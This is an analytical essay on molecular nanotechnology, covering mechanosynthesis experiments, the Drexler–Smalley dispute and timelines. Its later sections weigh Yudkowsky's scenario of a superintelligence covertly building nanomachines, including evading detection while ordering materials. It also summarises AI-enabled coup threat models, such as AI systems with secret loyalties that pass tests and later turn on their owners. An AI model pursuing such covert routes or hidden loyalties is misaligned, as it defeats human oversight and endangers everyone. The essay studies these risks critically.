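In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas meet at random. A chemist chooses the ingredients, the temperature and the catalyst, but can't control which molecules meet or at what angle. In mechanosynthesis, a machine controls both. It holds a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool, moves it to a chosen point on the object it is building and presses until a bond forms. When the tool pulls away, either the new bond or a bond on the tool's side has to break. If the tool is well designed, the bond on its side breaks and the new atoms stay on the object.

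A nanofactory would do this with an enormous number of tiny arms, then join what they make into larger and larger parts. In letters introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler explains that computers would control the arms and that the factory would contain no living cells. His 1992 design has ten stages and ends with an object 20 centimetres across. If it started with parts a nanometre wide, each stage would have to make parts about seven times as wide, on average, as those from the stage before.

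Drexler expects small machines to work fast because their parts travel shorter distances. The tip of a metre-long arm moving at a metre a second takes one second to travel the arm's length. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes a microsecond and can repeat the movement a million times a second. If each movement adds a part of the same size relative to the arm, the small arm makes a million times as much product for its weight in the same time.

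Even at that speed, a nanofactory would need a vast number of arms. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an arm that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would take about 800 billion years to make a kilogram. To do it in an hour, the factory would need about 7 million billion arms. If each arm contained 10 million carbon atoms, the arms together would weigh less than two grams. Most of the factory's weight would be in its conveyors, computers, cooling and larger machines.

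No ordinary factory could make so many arms, so the arms would have to make more arms, doubling in number about 53 times from a single arm. A finished nanofactory that weighed a few kilograms and made a kilogram an hour could produce its own weight in a few hours. The claim that nanofactories could multiply very quickly is based on this rate, but it assumes that they can make all their own parts at full speed and with very few mistakes.

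### Nanomaterials, chips and cells

A nanofactory would start with molecules and build upwards. Chip plants work from the top down, projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer and then etching or coating the exposed areas. This forms billions of features at once, but the exact arrangement of atoms differs from one feature to the next. The makers of nanomaterials, such as the particles in sunscreen, have less control over position. They control the average size and composition of a very large number of particles, but not where each atom goes.

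Biology comes closer. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of genetic code specifies. In bacteria, it joins up to about 20 a second, with roughly one mistake per thousand to ten thousand. Cells also make new ribosomes, so molecular machines that follow instructions and help build more of themselves are possible.

But a ribosome makes only flexible chains that fold up in water, and it can't place a carbon atom at an arbitrary point on a crystal. Ribosomes are therefore good evidence that programmable molecular machinery is possible, but much weaker evidence that stiff machines could build diamond or silicon in a vacuum at a million steps a second.

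### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler set out the physics of nanofactories in *Nanosystems*. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

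Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. A machine would hold a whole molecule, and its bonds would keep most of the molecule's atoms in place while one end reacted. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then changed his argument, replying that machines using something like enzymes would need water and so couldn't make anything unstable in water. Cells can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals, so he asked how such a machine could build a laser or a computer memory. If the machines worked without water, he said, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

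Drexler's best argument was that controlling the positions of molecules can replace much of what water and enzymes do in a cell. A machine that keeps molecules apart until they are meant to react prevents most unwanted reactions. If it then holds two of them in the right alignment, their natural vibrations bring them together more than a trillion times a second. When a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the molecules, their positions or the surrounding atoms, or choose something else to build.

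Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He accepted that a robot arm could force two molecules to react, but he thought they would usually react in the wrong way, because the atoms can rearrange along many paths and the arm controls only a few directions of movement. He had seen no convincing reason to think that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The exchange showed that the objection about fingers did not count against Drexler's design. It did not settle how many reactions would work, or how reliably, because neither man had experimental evidence. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took Smalley's reply as agreement that assemblers could use tools like enzymes. But Smalley thought that such tools would confine the machines to water. In a letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*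 (2004), Drexler made the fair complaint that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

An article sympathetic to Drexler in The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. That is weak evidence that a nanofactory would work, since a complicated design can survive years of criticism and still fail when someone tries to build it. Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with the scientist Adam Marblestone make the more careful claim that some form of programmable atomically precise manufacturing "has not been disproved".

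In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed *Nanosystems* and reached a similar position. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems would eventually be able to carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to theory.

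The committee neither endorsed nor rejected nanofactories, but it left open the figures that matter most for AI risk, including copying time and running cost. A nanofactory that took a year to copy itself, or cost more to run than an ordinary plant, would be a major scientific achievement but would give an AI little that robots couldn't.

### Moving single atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. As the tip moves, changes in the current reveal individual atoms, and the tip can also push or pull them. In 1989, IBM researchers used such a microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms rested on the metal without forming strong chemical bonds.

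In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical contact alone. By a broad definition, this was mechanosynthesis. But it was hard to turn into a dependable way of building things, partly because experimenters seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of a tip are arranged, so two tips that look the same can behave differently.

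Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide, and they scatter tall, identical molecules on another piece of silicon below it. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the end of the probe. The molecule can also react with the probe, so the researchers call it a molecular tool. The structure grows on the probe, and when one tool is spent, they move the probe to a fresh one.

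Each tool has a rigid cage, three legs that attach to the silicon, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by an iodine atom. Removing the iodine makes the carbon highly reactive. In the first experiments, the researchers covered the probe in hydrogen, lined up a tool with one of the hydrogen atoms, set the voltage to zero and brought the probe and tool together. The tool removed a single hydrogen atom, though not necessarily the intended one, in 27 of 28 trials. In the only failure, the tool seems to have broken, and a large patch of the surface lost its hydrogen.

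### The first carbon structures

A builder has to add atoms as well as remove them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report using the same kind of tool to add carbon. They first use a voltage pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe, which leaves two reactive spots. They line up a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms with these spots and bring it closer by 50 picometres at a time, taking a new image after every attempt. (A picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre, and the two carbon atoms are about 120 picometres apart.) At some point the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the probe pulls back, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon pair topples over and bonds to the second spot.

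By repeating this, the team placed nine pairs in an X to form the 18-atom pattern. They also added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, and built two such chains side by side. The carbon pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on silicon without the protective hydrogen layer. The table gives the success rates from all three papers.

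| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Remove a second, to form a pair of reactive spots | 4.4 K | 24 of 24 |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared spots | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
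| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

The result on bare silicon looks a lot like Smalley's prediction. The same simple push sometimes added carbon and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom, and the carbon could settle in several positions. If each step works as planned 54 per cent of the time, five in a row would do so only about one time in 20. Blue and colleagues say they could target specific arrangements for only about five steps.

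Both teams then made success more likely by changing the conditions, as Drexler had suggested. Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the spots they wanted to use. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind, though that many successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. The team used it to take out about ten silicon atoms in an L shape, and once to correct a mistake by removing a stray atom.

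These experiments all took place in a vacuum, which counts heavily against Smalley's claim that any such system needs a liquid. His objection about the short list of reactions has held up better. The three papers demonstrate removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms, far less than the range of chemistry a general-purpose factory would need.

They also support the National Academies' caution about theory. Carbon is deposited only if the germanium-carbon bond breaks before the silicon-carbon bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds at 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively. The difference is only about 1 per cent and, if anything, suggests that the silicon-carbon bond would break first, but in the laboratory the germanium-carbon bond nearly always did.

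### Who pays for the work

All three papers come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Its funders are the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund. Freitas and Merkle, who wrote the 2004 survey of self-copying machines, co-wrote all three. The company hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents, and Blue and colleagues treat the data behind their paper as the company's intellectual property.

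The papers report failures and confidence intervals alongside their success rates, and the images agree fairly well with simulations. But the papers are preprints from a single company with a commercial interest in the outcome, so replication by an independent laboratory would be valuable.

In 2008, a British research council granted £1.5 million of public money over six years for work on mechanosynthesis.

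### Protein and DNA machines

In his letters, Drexler suggests starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, rather than with the microscope. These molecules would form simple machines, which engineers would use to build machines with more control. Chemists have made progress on the first step. In 2013, David Leigh's group described an artificial machine in which a ring slides along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. In 2017, the group reported a molecular robot that could make any one of four versions of a product, depending on its instructions.

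The 2013 machine took about 12 hours to make each link, whereas a ribosome makes about 20 a second. But a flask can hold around 10¹⁸ such machines, all working at once, so together they make enough product to weigh. The microscope, by contrast, can be aimed at an exact spot but works on only one object at a time.

DNA machines are much faster but less exact. In 2018, a group in Munich described an arm made of folded DNA that electric fields could swing between positions within milliseconds. It carried molecules and small particles over tens of nanometres, but it didn't bond atoms to chosen points on a solid. A nanofactory would have to be as precise as the microscope, use as many machines as Leigh did, and work far faster than either.

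### How far this is from a nanofactory

Cowie and colleagues don't say how long a placement takes, but each one requires several images, and an image of this kind usually takes at least tens of seconds. Even one placement a minute would be 60 million times slower than the rate Drexler proposed. At that pace, a million microscopes would deposit about 20 trillionths of a gram of carbon a year.

Reliability is the next problem. If the four steps that produced two side-by-side chains succeeded at the rates in the table, the whole sequence would work about 70 per cent of the time. That is impressive for eight atoms, but errors accumulate. At 93 per cent a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A machine that placed two atoms at a time and repaired nothing could make only about one mistake in 700,000 placements if it were to complete a million-atom part half the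 time. The carbon experiments made about one mistake in 15 placements. Better repairs would relax this requirement, but the machine would also have to detect its mistakes without stopping to take a picture.

The structures are also very simple. The carbon chains lie on a surface and do nothing, whereas a nanofactory needs solid parts that slide, turn and grip. Nobody has built a gear or a bearing by mechanosynthesis, let alone an arm that could carry out the next reaction. The experiments also required cooling with liquid helium or liquid nitrogen, while Drexler designed his machines to work at about room temperature.

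The system has no closure, meaning that it makes none of its own equipment. Chemists synthesise the tools in ordinary glassware, each tool works once, and a full-sized microscope does the positioning. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine molecular tools that could recharge one another and build more of the same tools. Making those tools work would be a first step towards closure, but they would still need machinery to hold and move them.

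Ordinary engineering might provide faster imaging and more probes, which would increase the speed a good deal. It is much less clear that anyone can shrink the whole positioning system to the size of a bacterium and have it build a copy of itself.

### Estimates of when one might exist

Few people have published estimates, and those who have are unsure. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still described the field as being in its early stages, and criticized the literature as dominated by older, speculative papers that took too little account of recent advances and practical limits.

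Hilton (2022), in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, relies largely on Open Philanthropy's report and on an essay by a researcher with a relevant doctorate. The essay gives the most specific figures, which its author calls rough and unstable:

- There is a 20 to 70 per cent chance that some form of advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, including forms quite different from Drexler's.
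- If it is possible, the median date for its arrival is 2110.
- Allowing for the chance that it is impossible, there is a 4 to 5 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040. This falls to 1 or 2 per cent if it has to arrive before AI transforms the economy.

The author is more doubtful about a system close to Drexler's that could make its own weight in products within three days for no more than $1,000 a kilogram, and gives it a 5 to 25 per cent chance of being feasible.

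These figures are one person's judgement and predate the Canadian results. One of the author's main reasons for expecting a long wait, that atomic manipulation had hardly improved since IBM's xenon atoms, is now weaker. The author also guessed that well-targeted research received $10 million to $100 million a year, mostly for work with scanning microscopes at Canadian Bank Note and an American company, Zyvex, but didn't consider this the most promising route. The Canadian project has since produced the first controlled carbon structures, so that route deserves somewhat more credit.

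This evidence still doesn't justify moving the median date several decades earlier. The essay also gave engineering reasons for a long wait, which an 18-atom pattern hardly affects. A larger pattern of the same kind wouldn't change much either. A molecular tool that built another working tool would be a much better reason to expect nanofactories sooner.

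## Whether an AI could build nanotechnology quickly and unnoticed

The essay that gives advanced nanotechnology a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 attributes at least half of that chance to cases in which AI transforms the economy first. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in secret, starting from an economy much like today's. The best-known version of his argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

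### Yudkowsky's argument

In Yudkowsky's story, an AI with internet access designs biological molecules that assemble themselves into a crude machine. It gets the molecules through commercial services, with help from a person who doesn't know the customer is an AI. The crude machine builds better machines from stronger materials, and these copy themselves until the AI no longer needs human industry.

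He had been telling versions of this story for about ten years. In an earlier one, the AI goes through several generations of machines and has no interest in earning money along the way, because it will soon be able to rearrange matter directly.

The argument has four premises:

1. Molecular machines that can build many things, including copies of themselves, are physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could design them with few experiments.
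3. It could obtain a first stage through existing commercial services.
4. Nobody would notice in time to stop it.

The story is true only if all four premises are, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who thought each premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, would put the whole story at about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky is far more confident because he thinks a powerful enough mind would not find any of this difficult.

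### A lower bound on what a superintelligence could do

Yudkowsky calls the story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better that no human has thought of. He isn't predicting that events will go this way. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, he uses the example of nanomachines that destroy all the world's GPUs to illustrate how powerful an AI would have to be to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He adds that he doesn't advocate destroying the GPUs.

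A lower bound is still a strong claim, because it holds only if the AI could do what the story describes. It also combines a claim about what physics allows with one about what an AI could work out in time. The technical analysis behind the story, mainly Drexler's, supports only the claim about physics.

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on nanotechnology much less. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could develop such technology, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and not much testing. But they say this guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument, and that the book's takeover story doesn't assume a general ability to build with atomic precision.

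According to Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the AI in that story invents microscopic self-copying factories only after it has started a pandemic and improved itself into a true superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares still take the faster route seriously, though. They think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and humanity loses.

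### Whether proteins could build something stronger

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae and ribosomes already do much of what a nanofactory would do. They argue that engineers should be able to improve on biology because they can make several changes at once, while evolution can only accumulate changes that each help on their own. If an improvement requires five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 would have all five, which is too few for the combination to spread.

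Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about materials. The forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In their view, evolution uses proteins because small mutations can improve them, not because they are the best material for machines. They cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or a similar crystal. In theory, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work.

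The blogger bhauth disputes the comparison with diamond in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Yudkowsky had argued that animals don't have diamond bones because the right combination of mutations had probably never arisen. He saw little reason to think that diamond would be physically hard for enzymes to make.

According to bhauth, the obstacle is that adding carbon to a diamond requires highly reactive molecules, which form only in extreme conditions and which enzymes can't stabilise. The minerals in bone, by contrast, come from ions that dissolve in water, so proteins can carry the ions to where the body needs them.

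One commenter objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time, for example when they make fats. bhauth replied that those reactions depend on nearby chemical groups, and that it is especially hard to attach a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom that already has three. The commenter agreed that making diamond with enzymes would be very hard, but could still think of a few routes that might work.

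bhauth also doubts that diamond is such a good material. Large pieces fail at cracks and flaws long before their bonds reach their theoretical strength, and carbon fibre is cheaper and more reliable. This matters less for microscopic machines, because a very small part can be nearly free of flaws.

The chemistry is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's story, in which proteins have to build something stronger than themselves. The Canadian experiments don't show that proteins could do this, because a microscope, not a protein, did the positioning. An AI could avoid the problem by building everything out of biological materials, but its machines would then lose much of their supposed advantage over living things.

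Yudkowsky and Soares answer that proteins already help make bone and wood, and could make tools that make better tools. They think it is "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce tiny devices that position individual atoms. But nobody has made such a device, and Open Philanthropy was "highly uncertain" whether tiny self-replicating machines that could consume the Earth's resources were possible.

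The essay estimates a 20 to 70 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible. Greater intelligence can't make an impossible machine work, so anyone who accepts this estimate should give Yudkowsky's story at most a 70 per cent chance, however capable they expect AI to become.

### How far thinking can replace experiment

*AGI Ruin* begins with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky infers that human knowledge and human learning speed won't limit advanced AI. He also argues that a superintelligence could learn from much less evidence than people need. In theory, one bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread across the remaining hypotheses, so 20 yes-or-no tests could at best pick out one design from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

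That is an upper limit on learning, and real experiments usually fall far short of it. To reach it, each test would have to divide the remaining designs evenly and never give a wrong answer. A working design would also have to be among the million at the start.

Go is also unusually easy to learn without experiments, because a computer can reproduce its rules perfectly. The rules that govern atoms are well known too, but computers can't solve the equations exactly for anything as complicated as a molecular machine, so researchers must approximate. A good simulation of even a small system can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

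#### titotal's critique

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed progress on the kind of diamond machinery Yudkowsky had in mind. Freitas and Merkle had led a project that aimed to have nanofactories on sale by 2030, but nearly everyone in it worked on theory.

One of the project's papers simulated a tool with germanium atoms in its tip that lowered a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface. In four out of five runs, the carbon came away again when the tool pulled back. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tool left the carbon on the surface every time. titotal thought this unlikely, because the carbon would have less energy if it stayed on the tool. The first paper also found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, which would make it hard to run many of them close together.

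Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. He told titotal that his team had given up on diamond after ten months. The atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, and without an image the experimenters couldn't tell whether they had placed anything. The team switched to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

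titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Even with help from AI, researchers would have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment had failed. A Go program can play 100,000 games in a minute, but a laboratory can't speed up its work in the same way.

The Canadian results have made part of this critique outdated. titotal described the field as fairly dead, but a similar germanium-based tool has since placed carbon on silicon reliably. The same results also strengthen titotal's argument that theory can't replace experiments, because the calculated bond strengths had slightly favored the wrong outcome.

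Nanofactories may not need diamond. Drexler chose it mainly as a difficult test case, so a failure with diamond would not rule out nanofactories made of other materials.

titotal's critique also has a narrower target than Yudkowsky's argument. It deals with the next decade or so and assumes that AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. titotal expects that even a far more capable AI would run into slow experiments, but calls this a guess about two speculative technologies at once.

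#### The reply that intelligence reduces testing

In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a very fast thinker would end up waiting for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip would still take an hour and 12 minutes.

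The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to develop a machine, including two years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would get through the other 18 years' work in about 16 hours, but would still wait two years for the experiments. To finish within a month, it would have to cut the waiting by about 96 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to do this. The AI could find answers in old data, run many rough tests at once or build faster equipment. If it couldn't decide between several theories, it could design something that would work whichever one was true.

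They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data, years before the 1919 eclipse confirmed it. The history partly supports them. In 1911, Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and he corrected the mistake by 1915 without any eclipse results. But Einstein was looking for a simple law, while nanotechnology researchers already know the relevant laws and must work out what they imply for machines made of thousands or millions of atoms.

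The other historical example, the Human Genome Project, finished two years early on a 15-year schedule and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Better methods helped, since researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still saved only about 13 per cent of the planned time.

Kraus takes a middle position. He thinks that these techniques could greatly speed up research, but that microscopic self-copying factories might still be very hard to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

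#### What AI had shown by 2026

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without planet-sized computers. He notes in *AGI Ruin* that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts those shapes on ordinary computers. AlphaFold 2 learned patterns from proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured, so it didn't need to do the full calculation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a problem must be out of reach because calculating it in full is impossible.

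However, those measurements took a lot of laboratory work. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) stresses that AI tools for predicting protein shapes depended on decades of laborious experiments. It adds that the tools still perform poorly on proteins that sit in membranes and on how some proteins change shape. Shape changes matter especially here because a protein machine has to move to work.

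Much less data exists on mechanosynthesis than AlphaFold had on protein structures. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, while the success rates in the three Canadian papers come from fewer than 800 attempts at a handful of reactions. An AI would have to collect far more data or succeed with less than AlphaFold used.

GPT-5's work in the Boston laboratory also depended on tens of thousands of experiments. But GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, and the tests were cheap, so it had little reason to run fewer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how few experiments a better system would need.

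*AGI Ruin* acknowledges that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. The AI would instead have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a very different problem. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence could do this, but neither AlphaFold nor GPT-5 has done it on anything like this scale.

### Getting a first stage without attracting attention

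The third premise is already partly true, since companies make DNA and proteins to order. (Screening those orders is one proposed control.) The harder problem is designing a protein machine that could build a better machine. titotal doubts that such a machine would help much, because a tool on a floppy protein would face the same chemical problems as a tool on a microscope, with less control over its position. The AI could use many proteins at once, but it would have to get them to work without guiding each one.

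If the first design failed, the AI would need another round of testing, and each round would be another chance for someone to become suspicious. If each round had a 2 per cent chance of exposing the project, for example, the AI would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds unnoticed, but only a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100. The second and fourth premises are connected because an AI that needed more experiments would find it harder to stay hidden.

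Yudkowsky argues that people have to get AI safety right on the first critical try. A commenter on *We will be around in 30 years*, a post critical of Yudkowsky's pessimism, replies that the AI also has to succeed on its first try, and before that has to run many experiments undetected. The comparison isn't exact, because experiments often fail, and a failed one needn't reveal who ordered it or why.

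A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"* thinks building the facilities for this research could easily take more than a year. They suggest a more realistic story might begin with an AI blackmailing the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme, which would be much more conspicuous than placing a few orders with a laboratory.

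How long all this would take is crucial, but as Nikita Sokolsky points out in *Contra EY* (2022), Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives no explicit timetable and only implies that events would move too fast for people to respond. A project that took a week might well escape notice, but one that took five years and needed its own laboratories probably would not. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt if they looked for one.

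The best opportunity to stop the AI would come before its machines began to multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the factories Drexler describes could double in number every hour. At that rate, a trillionth of a gram of them would grow to a kilogram in about two days.

The AI might not need to hide, however. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems begins with an AI that people have authorised to build nanotechnology. A company that wanted to sell nanofactories could give such an AI laboratories, staff and years of data, and the AI could then use the finished technology for its own purposes. This seems more plausible than the secret route because the AI wouldn't have to place secret orders or succeed with very few experiments, although it would be slower and give people more opportunities to inspect the work.

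### Whether the conclusion depends on nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's defenders often reply that an AI could take over in some other way. A commenter on bhauth's post argues that the case for AI risk needs only one successful route, and that an AI could wait until robots were widely used and then take control of them. Someone in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion argues that nanotechnology could come after a takeover, since an AI that already ruled through human workers could spend decades developing it, using every laboratory in the world.

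The reply is correct that an AI takeover doesn't logically require nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence could quickly become independent of human infrastructure, and nanotechnology is his main example of how. If the example failed, that claim would lose some support. Nobody could test whether a superintelligence would think of something else, so asserting that it would isn't an adequate defense.

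The route an AI takes also affects which precautions would help. Another commenter on bhauth's post argues that the measures needed against a sudden takeover are almost entirely different from those needed if people gradually became irrelevant. If an AI had to rely on robots, people could watch for the growth of factories and power stations, probably for years. If it could develop nanotechnology within weeks, counting robots would give no warning.

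### Engineering studies that assume abundant AI labour

The research group Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It quotes Cotra's claim that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could improve very quickly once they automated AI research, but it doesn't know whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology.

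Epoch AI proposes that researchers estimate how long AIs would take to develop a precisely defined technology, under stated assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. It could think of only one public example, Binder's study of a minimal solar power system that robots could build. Binder found that such a system could double in weeks.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a study would be useful for nanotechnology. Suppose a nanofactory required 100 new reactions, and each one took 200 trials of ten minutes. One microscope would need about 139 days, but 100 microscopes could finish in less than a day and a half. Now suppose researchers also had to redesign their tools 20 times, and chemists needed a month to make each new version. That would take 20 months however many microscopes they had. To estimate how quickly an AI could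 work, researchers would need to know which steps must happen one after another, as well as the total number of experiments.

Epoch AI responds to people who think such studies are hopeless by pointing to some that worked. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel into space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is a similar study, and after 34 years it is still too early to call it a success or a failure.

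Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to describe, such as a billion AIs that each match the top human experts. If a study showed that they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs presumably could too, and a calculation would support Yudkowsky's lower bound. If the study showed that they probably couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the two sides could argue about the specific abilities it would need.

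## How people could use the same facilities to seize power

An AI aligned to do exactly what its owner wants could still be dangerous if it ran the owner's factories. Rulers and company heads have always needed many other people to agree to work for them. Automated production would reduce that need and so weaken one of the main limits on what they can do.

Workers and soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. A general strike shut down the city, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and within hours lawmakers voted to end martial law. The strike would have hurt Kapp much less if Berlin's power stations had run without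 workers, and robots sent to the parliament in Seoul would not have held back unless somebody had designed them to.

### States that no longer need their people

Binder argues that governments are accountable partly because they need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. In a fully automated economy, machines would produce both the state's wealth and its weapons, and fewer and fewer people would be needed to operate the weapons. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", a country whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

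Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that a country's courts and legislature may matter a great deal when the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs people to police the streets, run the ministries and serve in the army, so full automation would test those institutions much more than oil has.

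The argument is also strongest if the government owns the machines or can tax them freely. If a few companies owned them, the state would depend on those companies for revenue, and the companies' owners might gain much of the influence that voters had lost.

Binder doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He estimates that everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. But people could live that well and still have no way to remove their government.

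### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. A president or general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every test and later turned on the government that bought them. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and hack computers until nobody could oppose them.

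*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises similar concerns. It argues that companies, states and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. Davidson co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent support, but other co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Plotters who were good enough at hacking or persuasion might take control of existing weapons, so a coup wouldn't necessarily require automated factories. The factories would matter more if the plotters needed a robot army. Thousands of people might learn of a suspicious order at an ordinary arms plant, but perhaps only a few would at an automated one. The factories would also help the plotters stay in power, because a general strike could no longer cut off their supplies.

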